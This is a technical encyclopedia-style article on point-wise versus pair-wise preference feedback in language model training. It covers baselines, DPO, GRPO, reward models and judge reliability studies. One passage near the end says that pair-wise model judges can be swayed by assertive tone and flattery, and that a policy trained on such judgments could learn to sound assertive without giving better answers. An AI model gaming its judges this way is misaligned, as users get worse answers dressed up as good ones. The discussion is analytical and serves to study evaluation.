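# Point-wise preference feedback in language model training

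## What a point-wise signal is and what it tells the policy

Point-wise preference feedback is a judgment of a single language model response, made without comparing it with another. Examples include a chatbot user's thumbs-down, a rater's score of 7 out of 10, and the pass or failure recorded when a test program runs generated code. Developers use these judgments, together with comparisons between responses, late in training, when the model can already write fluent text.

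A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, and developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers to instructions. Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey in the Findings of ACL 2026, that success at next-token prediction has little to do with being helpful, honest or safe, so a model with only this training may still produce false or harmful text. Preference training makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or automatic judges standing in for them, rate well. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. They also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the *reference model* π_ref, and penalize the policy for moving away from it.

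Song divides the creation of the training data into three stages. In response synthesis, developers take one or more responses to each prompt from an existing collection (offline data) or sample them from the current policy (on-policy data). In preference evaluation, a human rater, another language model or a program that checks answers judges the responses. In preference instantiation, developers turn these judgments into the training signal for the policy. The result is a set of triples, each containing a prompt, its candidate responses and their signal. Feedback becomes point-wise, pair-wise or group-wise at the instantiation stage.

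### Three forms of signal

A *point-wise signal* is a score or a yes/no label attached to one prompt–response pair (x, y) on its own. A *pair-wise signal* is a judgement that, of two responses to the same prompt, y_w (the winner) is better than y_l (the loser). A *group-wise signal* is a ranking of several responses to one prompt, or a set of scores normalised across them.

Song sorts the common training algorithms by these forms. The point-wise algorithms include Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a separate model scores each sampled response, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on responses labeled good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is pair-wise because it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is group-wise because it samples several responses to a prompt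 and compares each with the others.

Song says point-wise feedback is easy to obtain but lacks the relational structure that fine-grained training needs. This is true of yes/no labels, because two acceptable answers get the same label and remain unordered. It is less clear for numerical scores. Subtracting the scores of four responses rated on the same scale gives all six pairwise comparisons, but those comparisons are not enough to recover the scores.

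### How judges give labels and how training uses them

Training does not have to use an opinion in the form the judge gave it. Developers convert between forms in every direction, and each conversion loses information or requires an assumption.

Point-wise scores are easy to convert into comparisons. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a language model judge rated single outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred which of two outputs the judge preferred by comparing their ratings. The inferred preferences agreed with human labels 67.8% of the time on average across eleven open-source judges, and 73.6% of the time when the judge also had a reference answer. A five-point scale inevitably produces ties, which show no preference. Scores can also be converted into rankings, usually by sorting the responses by score, as *Small Reward Models via Backward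 Inference* (2026) describes. The same paper describes ranking responses from comparisons, using a vote or a tournament over all the pairs.

A developer can also do the reverse and split a comparison into two labels, marking the winner good and the loser bad. This requires a stronger assumption, because a rater who prefers one answer to another may think both are good or both are bad.

The most common conversion runs through a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict a score for a prompt–response pair. Its training data are often comparisons. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between two scores:

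P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model until the differences between its scores fit the recorded choices. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which concerns chat characters in a production system, trained two reward models on preference data, both starting from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. The first scores each response separately, and the second reads two responses together and classifies which is better. Both were used for evaluation, but only the first guided the reinforcement learning. The policy therefore received point-wise scores even though the underlying judgments were comparisons.

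Such scores are point-wise in form, but part of their content is arbitrary. If one adds 5 to the score of every response to a certain prompt, no difference changes and the reward model fits the comparisons exactly as well as before. A reward model of this kind therefore has no training signal for whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. A reward model that learns from yes/no labels does have one. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe the alternative for tasks such as mathematics and code, where developers can label each answer correct or incorrect and train an ordinary binary classifier without building any pairs. With s for the label (1 or 0) and p for the predicted probability of a correct answer, its loss is

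−[ s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p) ],

and adding a constant to the score behind p would spoil the fit.

Gao and colleagues also classify the training algorithms differently from Song. They build on a framework from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, in which nearly every method's update is an average of terms of the same form. Each term is the direction that would make a sampled response more likely, multiplied by a number called the *gradient coefficient*. A positive coefficient raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the coefficient's size sets how strong the effect is. Plain fine-tuning on example answers uses a coefficient of 1 throughout. Gao and colleagues classify a method by how many responses are needed to compute the coefficient, and call it point-wise if one is enough.

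The two schemes agree on most methods but differ on some. ReMax, a simplification of PPO, scores a sampled response and subtracts the score of a second response, which the policy produces by always taking its most probable next token. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues classify ReMax as pair-wise because of its coefficient, though they discuss it with the point-wise methods to keep the exposition smooth. They also note that ReMax and GRPO use each response individually in the loss once the coefficient is computed.

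| Method | What the judge supplies | Responses needed for the coefficient (Gao and colleagues) | Song's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | a score per response | one | point-wise |
| KTO | a good/bad label per response | one | point-wise |
| ReMax | a score per response | two | point-wise |
| GRPO | a score per response | a group | group-wise |
| DPO | a choice between two responses | two | pair-wise |

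In four of the five rows, the judge gives a single response a label or score. The methods differ in where they get the standard they compare that label or score against, and they need a standard because of the objective they share.

### The optimum that training aims at

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Training tries to make the average score high while keeping the policy near the reference model. For each prompt, the objective is to choose π so as to maximise

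E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π is the average over responses drawn from the policy. The second term is the *KL penalty*, with weight β. The penalty is the average of the *log-ratio* log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), also over the policy's responses. The log-ratio is zero when a response is as likely as it was at the start and positive when it has become more likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work the fact that this problem has an exact solution. One can check it in a few lines. Define

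V(x) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(x, y)/β) ],

where E_ref is the average over responses drawn from the reference model, and consider the policy

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − V(x))/β ).

Subtracting V(x) in the exponent makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = V(x) + β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If one puts this expression for r into the objective, the reference model drops out and what remains is

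V(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

A KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π_opt, and the log-ratio it assigns to each response is

log( π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = (r(x, y) − V(x))/β.

A response should become more likely if its score is above V(x) and less likely if it is below, so V(x) is the *prompt baseline*. It is also the highest value the objective can reach on this prompt, where the objective is the average score minus the KL penalty. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the solution in this form. Rafailov and colleagues use the partition function Z(x) = exp(V(x)/β), which contains the same information.

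The baseline V(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and β. It approaches the reference model's average score when β is very large and the best score the reference model can reach when β is very small. With a very small β, only responses that score near that best should gain probability.

One could estimate V(x) by sampling many responses from the reference model and averaging exp(r/β), but in practice rare responses with very high scores dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if scores have a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. This is an unfavourable case, and bounded scores and a larger β make the average much easier to estimate, but the difficulty is why so many methods avoid the baseline.

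### Where each form gets its baseline

Pairs avoid it by subtraction. For two responses to the same prompt, V(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [ log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ].

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the policy in training for π_opt and obtain the DPO loss for one recorded preference:

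L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ).

Lowering this loss widens the gap between the log-ratios of the winner and loser. The update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The loss doesn't use a reward model or an estimate of V(x).

A group estimates a baseline from its own scores. In GRPO, the policy produces G responses to one prompt, a judge scores each of them, and the *advantage* of response i is

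A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

This number replaces the score in the update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. It took the group mean as the baseline partly to save computation, since PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. The paper also observes that scoring relative to a group suits reward models trained on comparisons, because they have learned only how answers to the same question differ.

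A single label supplies no baseline. Whether this matters depends on where the response came from. If it came from the current policy, subtracting a constant from all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the expected update. Because probabilities sum to one, pushing up every response in proportion to how often the policy produces it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 0.6 makes its response more likely, but over many samples higher-scoring responses get larger increases, so the 0.6 response becomes less likely relative to them. PPO can therefore learn from separate scores with an imperfect baseline, though its updates are noisier.

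This cancellation fails with offline data. Richemond and colleagues show that when the responses don't come from the policy being trained, omitting V(x) or replacing it with another function biases the update. Without a baseline, training raises the probability of a stored response with a score of 0.6, whatever the alternatives would have scored, because the policy never samples those alternatives during training.

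### Two prompts worked through

Suppose β = 0.5 and two prompts with four possible responses each, all equally likely (25%) under the reference model. On an easy prompt the responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. On a hard prompt they score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, r/β is 2r, so the baselines are

V(easy) = 0.5 · log[ (e^1.8 + e^1.4 + e^1.2 + e^0.4)/4 ] = 0.5 · log 3.73 ≈ 0.66,

V(hard) = 0.5 · log[ (e^0.8 + e^0.6 + e^0.4 + e^0.2)/4 ] = 0.5 · log 1.69 ≈ 0.26.

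The table gives each response's optimal log-ratio and probability, its label under a fixed threshold of 0.5, and its GRPO advantage if the four responses form the group (with a standard deviation that divides by four).

| Prompt | Score | Optimal log-ratio | Optimal probability | Label at 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | +0.48 | 40.6% | good | +1.18 |
| Easy | 0.7 | +0.08 | 27.2% | good | +0.39 |
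| Easy | 0.6 | −0.12 | 22.3% | good | 0 |
| Easy | 0.2 | −0.92 | 10.0% | bad | −1.57 |
| Hard | 0.4 | +0.28 | 32.9% | bad | +1.34 |
| Hard | 0.3 | +0.08 | 27.0% | bad | +0.45 |
| Hard | 0.2 | −0.12 | 22.1% | bad | −0.45 |
| Hard | 0.1 | −0.32 | 18.1% | bad | −1.34 |

Training should make the 0.6 answer on the easy prompt less likely, because the model has better answers available, and the 0.4 answer on the hard prompt more likely, because the model has nothing better. The fixed threshold labels these two the other way round and also mislabels the 0.3 answer, so three of the eight labels are wrong. No single threshold can label both prompts correctly, because the easy prompt needs one between 0.6 and 0.7 and the hard prompt needs one between 0.2 and 0.3.

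If one keeps the numerical scores but uses 0.5 as the baseline for both prompts, the target probabilities add up to 137% for the four easy responses and 62% for the four hard ones. V(x) is the baseline at which they add up to 100%. Richemond and colleagues note that a constant baseline recovers the optimal policy if the true baseline is the same for every prompt. They also note that KTO assumes a constant partition function across the prompts in a batch, which would be wrong for these two prompts.

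The six pairs of responses to the easy prompt have score differences from 0.1 (0.7 against 0.6) to 0.7 (0.9 against 0.2), while the differences on the hard prompt range from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference is 0.1 both for the easy pair with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and for the hard pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would therefore choose the better response 52.5% of the time in both pairs, and the optimal gap between the log-ratios is 0.2 for both. DPO needs no threshold, so it makes no threshold error. But even though the gap is the same, one response in the easy pair should become more likely and the other less likely, while both responses in the hard pair should become more likely.

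The comparison does not contain this information, and splitting the comparison into labels does not add it. Of the twelve pairs in the example, eight split correctly into a response that should rise and one that should fall. In each of the other four, one response gets the wrong label. For example, the hard 0.3 is labeled bad when it loses to the 0.4.

The group advantages come closer to the right directions. They have the correct sign for seven responses and are zero for the 0.6, which equals its group's mean. The group mean is below V(x) here, as an average under the reference model always is unless every response scores the same. In practice, the gap closes during training because the policy comes to favour the better answers. This raises the mean of later groups (to about 0.71 at the optimal probabilities), and the 0.6 then falls below it. Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback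 when scores are close together, as on the hard prompt, because it magnifies their differences from the mean. The poor answer that scored 0.4 therefore gets a larger push (1.34) than the good one that scored 0.9 (1.18). Song's simplified account of GRPO subtracts the mean but leaves out the division, which would make the pushes 0.15 and 0.30.

### What the level of a score adds

Adding 0.5 to every score on the hard prompt would raise its responses to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 without changing any pair difference or group advantage. Someone who receives only comparisons or normalised scores therefore cannot distinguish a prompt that the model answers well from one on which every answer is poor. The difference is visible in the separate scores, where the best original score on the hard prompt is lower than three of the four scores on the easy prompt.

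Researchers disagree about how useful the absolute level of the scores is to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the example, V(hard) and the scores both rise by 0.5, and the optimal probabilities don't change. On this view, the level is irrelevant to the objective. Matrenok and colleagues, however, argue that absolute scores contain strictly more information than relative ones, and that the extra information changes training when there are few responses per prompt.

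Both claims are correct, because they concern different amounts of data. Knowing the differences between all possible responses would determine the target probability of each one, since probabilities must sum to one. But a data set typically contains only two of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. The DPO loss for the hard pair depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The optimal values, +0.28 and +0.08, have a gap of 0.2, but −0.50 and −0.70 have the same gap and therefore the same loss. In the second case, probability moves from both judged responses to text that nobody has judged. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fell together and training became unstable or ineffective. A score together with a baseline rules out the second solution by setting a separate target for each response.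 This advantage depends on having a decent baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0.26, the targets for the hard pair would be −0.20 and −0.40, so training would again lower the probabilities of both responses.

The level is more immediately useful to the developer. If every response to a prompt scores badly, the developer needs better candidates, perhaps from a stronger model or a human writer, because reordering poor answers gains little. In the example, the optimal policy raises the average score on the hard prompt only from 0.25 to about 0.27. Song similarly points out that training can only select among behaviours the pipeline's synthesis stage has produced.

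All this assumes that a 0.4 on one prompt means the same as a 0.4 on another. A judge needs a scale to rate two responses in separate sittings, but not to compare them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) had a language model rate features of chat exchanges from 0 to 10 instead of comparing exchanges two at a time. This took 2,400 calls to the model instead of 32,000, but the scale had to be anchored on the whole population of replies to make ratings from separate calls comparable. The model also had to be told not to play safe, because otherwise its ratings piled up between 5 and 7. Scores bunched that closely carry little information about how good a response is or how it ranks against others.

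### Equal scores and single responses

Groups and pairs also need variation. If all responses in a group get the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty affects the update. Song describes the same problem in judging, where even a human expert cannot state a meaningful preference among near-identical responses from a model, and the gradient vanishes.

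With pass/fail scores, such as those from program tests, all the answers in a group often get the same score on hard prompts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With a group of 64, the probability falls to about 4%, but the developer has to generate and check eight times as many answers. The policy could still learn from each failure separately if the prompt baseline were known. With β = 0.5, a success scoring 1 and a failure 0, that baseline is 0.5 · log(0.95 + 0.05 · e²) ≈ 0.14, and the optimal log-ratio of a failed answer is about −0.28. But the baseline estimated from eight failures is zero, so the group gives no training signal.

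A single stored response has no partner for a comparison, and its reward equals the mean of its group of one. Richemond and colleagues point out that most data in user logs consist of a prompt, one response and perhaps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users leave these single reactions at a much larger scale than comparisons, which generally come from paid raters. Comparisons also become harder to make as models improve and both candidates are strong. To train on single reactions, a developer has to learn the baseline, compute it from stored samples of the reference model, or assume one value for many prompts.

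## Scores and comparisons asked of the same judges

A baseline is only useful if the labels are sound, and many researchers doubt that people can score responses consistently one at a time. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed comparative judgment, in which a person judges which of two items better meets a criterion. The method assumes that people are more reliable when they compare two items than when they rate each alone. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the method made teachers' marking of student writing more consistent and accurate.

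### Harsh and lenient raters

Raters mean different things by the same score. One gives a 5 to any answer without an obvious mistake, and another keeps the 5 for answers she could not improve. A rater's standard can also drift, for example after twenty poor answers in a row. The argument for comparisons is that neither difference affects them, because the rater applies the same standard to both answers.

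Suppose response A to a prompt is better than response B, and any rater who saw both would say so. A lenient rater happens to receive B and a harsh rater receives A, each along with three responses to other prompts.

| Rater | Response | Its rating | Ratings of the other three | Rater's mean | Centred rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | B | 4 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Harsh | A | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

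The raw ratings put B ahead by one point, so a developer who turned them into a preference pair would train the policy towards the worse response. Subtracting each rater's mean puts A ahead by 1.5 points. Researchers often also divide by the rater's standard deviation, which gives a *z-score*. This stops a rater who uses the whole scale from outweighing one who stays between 3 and 4.

Centring assumes that the two raters received batches of similar quality. If the second rater gave low scores because the three responses were bad, not out of harshness, centring makes A look better than it is. A single mean per rater also does not correct for drift. A rater who averages 4 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon needs a separate mean for each session. Centring is impossible for a person who leaves only one rating.

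A developer who assigns the raters can avoid the problem by having the same raters score every response to a prompt. If the lenient rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, and the harsh rater gives A a 3 and B a 2, then A averages 4 and B averages 3, which is the right order without any correction.

### Two experiments with translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked which kind of judgment is more reliable. They did so because an earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 user ratings of translated product titles had failed, and its developers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

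For the new experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues selected 400 pairs of machine translations of TED talks from German into English. The translations in each pair had similar lengths but differed as much as possible in quality, according to an automatic measure. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For the other task, fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether each rater answered consistently.

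The agreement measure was Krippendorff's α, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judgment | α between raters | Mean α within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, z-scored per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pair-wise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |

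Before any correction, the students agreed with each other about equally poorly in both tasks. Z-scoring the ratings improved agreement by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from students using the scale differently. There is no equivalent correction for choices. On repeated items, the students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but with so few raters the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). These items are the closest the experiment comes to measuring drift, but they cannot separate drift from carelessness.

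Removing the least consistent judges raised α more for ratings than for choices. The eight most consistent raters reached an α of 0.51 on z-scored ratings, while the five most consistent choosers reached 0.39. Removing the most disputed items instead, up to 30% of them, gave choices a slightly higher α than ratings, 0.35 compared with 0.32. The students found comparing a little easier than rating, but had trouble with pairs whose translations were similar or similarly bad.

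Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment and used it to improve the translation system by reinforcement learning. They measured the result in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on choices. Both gains are small compared with the up to 7 points that training directly on human translations of such talks would have added.

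The paper attributes the advantage of ratings partly to reliability, but one of its own control experiments makes that explanation hard to accept in full.

When they replaced the students' judgments with simulated ones calculated from the human translations, ratings led again, by 28.2 to 27.8, even though there was no rater inconsistency. More likely, ratings led because they give the reward model a target for each of the 800 translations, while a choice indicates only which translation in a pair is better.

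*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later pointed out that well-known work on summarization had promoted pair-wise preferences without evaluating how reliable they were.

Song, Riley and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2025, with the same three professional translators judging each item in every condition. In the point-wise condition, a translator saw one translation and marked each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the second condition, the translator did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, the translator only said which of the two was better, and whether it was much better. The researchers z-scored the error scores, converted all the results into "first better", "second better" or "tie", and calculated α on these verdicts.

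| Languages | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors barely improved on scoring each one separately. The clear gain came in English to German, when translators marked errors with both translations in view. More consistent marking helps explain this gain. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both only 27% of the time if they saw them separately, but 68% if they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Even professionals overlook errors in one text that they mark in another, so Thurstone's assumption holds for the details of a judgment. It mattered much less for the overall verdict on which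 translation system was better, which stayed stable across all three conditions. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors.

### Ratings that contradict choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and choices measure the same thing, which low agreement between raters does not reveal. The researchers collected both for the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, chose between two responses or called them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo made each choice twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and the researchers recorded a tie if its answer changed. They then inferred a preference from each pair of ratings and checked it against the choice.

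| Outcome | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 comparisons) | Crowdworkers (500 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choice agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues summarize this as disagreement in about 60% of cases. Most of the disagreements involve a tie, but overall agreement is hardly better than chance. If ratings and choices were independent and each kept its own share of ties and winners, they would agree in 38% of the model's comparisons and 33% of the crowdworkers'. When both methods produced a winner, they picked opposite ones 38% of the time for the model and 34% for the crowdworkers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

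Part of this disagreement is ordinary noise. All the responses came from one model, and the pairs with contradictory verdicts were closer in quality than the others. Separate groups of thirteen crowdworkers did the two tasks, so the human figures also include disagreement between people. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, so its result is a cleaner test. In a smaller check with GPT-4, the two methods still disagreed in 50% of cases.

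Seeing a second response may also change what a judge pays attention to. In one example, the crowdworkers who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings with both responses in view. These disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, which suggests that a numerical scale alone doesn't make judgments consistent.

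The method also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses to 553 new instructions. Crowdworkers then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over an Alpaca response picked at random.

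| How the crowdworkers judged | Selection trained on ratings | Selection trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each method of judging favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. The difference of 0.7 points in the second row is too small to declare a winner with 553 instructions, but the 5.9-point lead in the first row disappears when the judges rate responses instead of comparing them. A developer who trains on comparisons and reports a pair-wise win rate, as is common, may be partly measuring how well the training and the test match.

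### Irrelevant differences in style

The translators and crowdworkers had no answer key, so disagreement between two methods could not show which was wrong. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing features of a response that should not affect its quality. They tested three of these features, which they call *distractors*: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery.

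The judges were four open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. They judged answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, either scoring each answer from 1 to 7 or choosing between two, with ties allowed. The judges compared each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Another model then rewrote the judge's less preferred answer, adding one distractor without changing its facts or errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

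| Distractor | Flips with separate scores | Flips with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordiness | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

All four judges showed the same pattern, and the large models were no more resistant overall than the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues explain that comparing two answers draws attention to the differences between them. When both meet the stated criterion equally well, only tone and style are left to decide the choice. A judge scoring a single answer checks it against the criterion and has no second answer to make its tone stand out.

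Rounding probably contributes too. Suppose an assertive tone raises a judge's impression of an answer from 5.1 to 5.3 on the seven-point scale. Both round to 5, so the score doesn't change, but the difference is enough to decide a choice between two answers. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of the same size. A low flip rate can therefore come from insensitivity, especially since a change from a preference to a tie doesn't count as a flip under this definition.

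Two further experiments address this objection. They used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When two responses followed all the rules and differed only in a distractor, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. The choices tied in only 2% to 7%, although a tie was the correct answer and the instructions told the judge to consider formatting alone. The second experiment paired a response that followed every rule with an assertive one that broke one, two or three. The assertive tone sharply reduced the accuracy of choices when the response broke one or two rules, but the accuracy of scores stayed about the same. The scores were therefore sensitive enough to reflect a broken rule, but these experiments don't show whether they would reflect subtler differences, such as a clearer explanation.

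A model developer could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench in a more assertive tone, without improving their content. The models rose considerably in a ranking based on choices and moved less in one based on scores. A policy trained on such choices could presumably learn to sound more assertive without giving better answers.

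They recommend separate scores for tasks such as instruction following and correctness, where a judge can check each response against a criterion. They advise against binary choices when the responses are close in quality, because a choice then exaggerates a small difference or invents one. They tested three distractors and mainly one criterion, and they did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had produced or rewritten the data.

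Song's survey cites the paper for the claim that point-wise feedback lacks relational structure. The paper is an odd source for this claim because its main result favours separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues do mention in their background section that separate scores may lack comparative information and make subtle differences hard to see, but a reader who knows the paper only from the survey would expect the opposite result.

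Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats these cycles as one of two basic inconsistencies in model judges, along with contradictions between scores and choices.

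### Ties and lost differences

Later experiments support the finding that model judges pick winners on little evidence. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of good answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair, and the rate exceeded 20% for about a quarter of the pairs. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The 13.6% comes from repeating the same question, so it is not comparable with the 35% that Tripathi and colleagues found after rewriting an answer. The study was small, and average scores above 9 out of 10 left little room for the answers' scores to differ.

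Judge models often give different responses nearly the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that when a judge rated the same response repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common score. Responses that GPT-4 had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%.

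The strongest evidence against separate scores comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). Its judge, GPT-5, scored responses from 0 to 100, though it used only about twenty values, and also compared them directly in 7,000 pairs. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and a stored reference score for each response served as the standard.

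| Method | Ties | Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | Share of the possible gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct choices | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The last column compares the judge's selection with a perfect one, where 0% means no better than picking at random. The judge gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its decisions were correct, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates both methods' results. Landesberg also notes that choices did not outperform scores in every stricter test with four candidates.

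Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which a tie was correct, while most of Landesberg's pairs had a real difference in their reference scores, so a reluctance to declare ties would hurt a judge only in the first experiment and could help it in the second. Landesberg's judge, GPT-5, was also a much stronger model, but the experiment didn't test whether it would resist distractors. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that inconsistent verdicts concentrate in close pairs, which often matter least for the overall ranking. Close pairs may matter more in preference training, where both candidates often come from the same policy and are similar in quality.

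In Landesberg's data, the separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Scores like these are therefore better for finding prompts on which a model does badly than for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

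Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons may come from calibration. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured model reviewers against human scores of academic papers and found that the advantage of comparisons disappeared after recalibration. Comparisons had put scores closer to the human scale but had not ranked the papers better. A score's position on the scale matters when training compares single scores with a fixed threshold, but a developer with many ratings from the same judge can estimate and correct a shift in the scale.

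## Reward models trained on ratings and yes/no criteria

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy writes during training, and human raters cannot supply them fast enough. Developers therefore train a reward model on labels for stored responses, then use it to score new responses as the policy writes them. Song describes this method for PPO, with comparisons as the training data. Ratings and yes/no labels also work, but they change what the reward model's score means.

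### Three losses and what they fix

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the end of a response into a number r(x, y). The training loss determines what that number means.

| Label | Loss | What the score estimates | What stays arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating s | (r(x, y) − s)² | the average rating | nothing |
| Yes (s = 1) or no (s = 0) | −[ s log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(r(x, y))) ] | the log-odds of a yes | nothing |
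| Choice of y_w over y_l | −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) | the log-odds of the choice, as a difference between two scores | a constant for each prompt |

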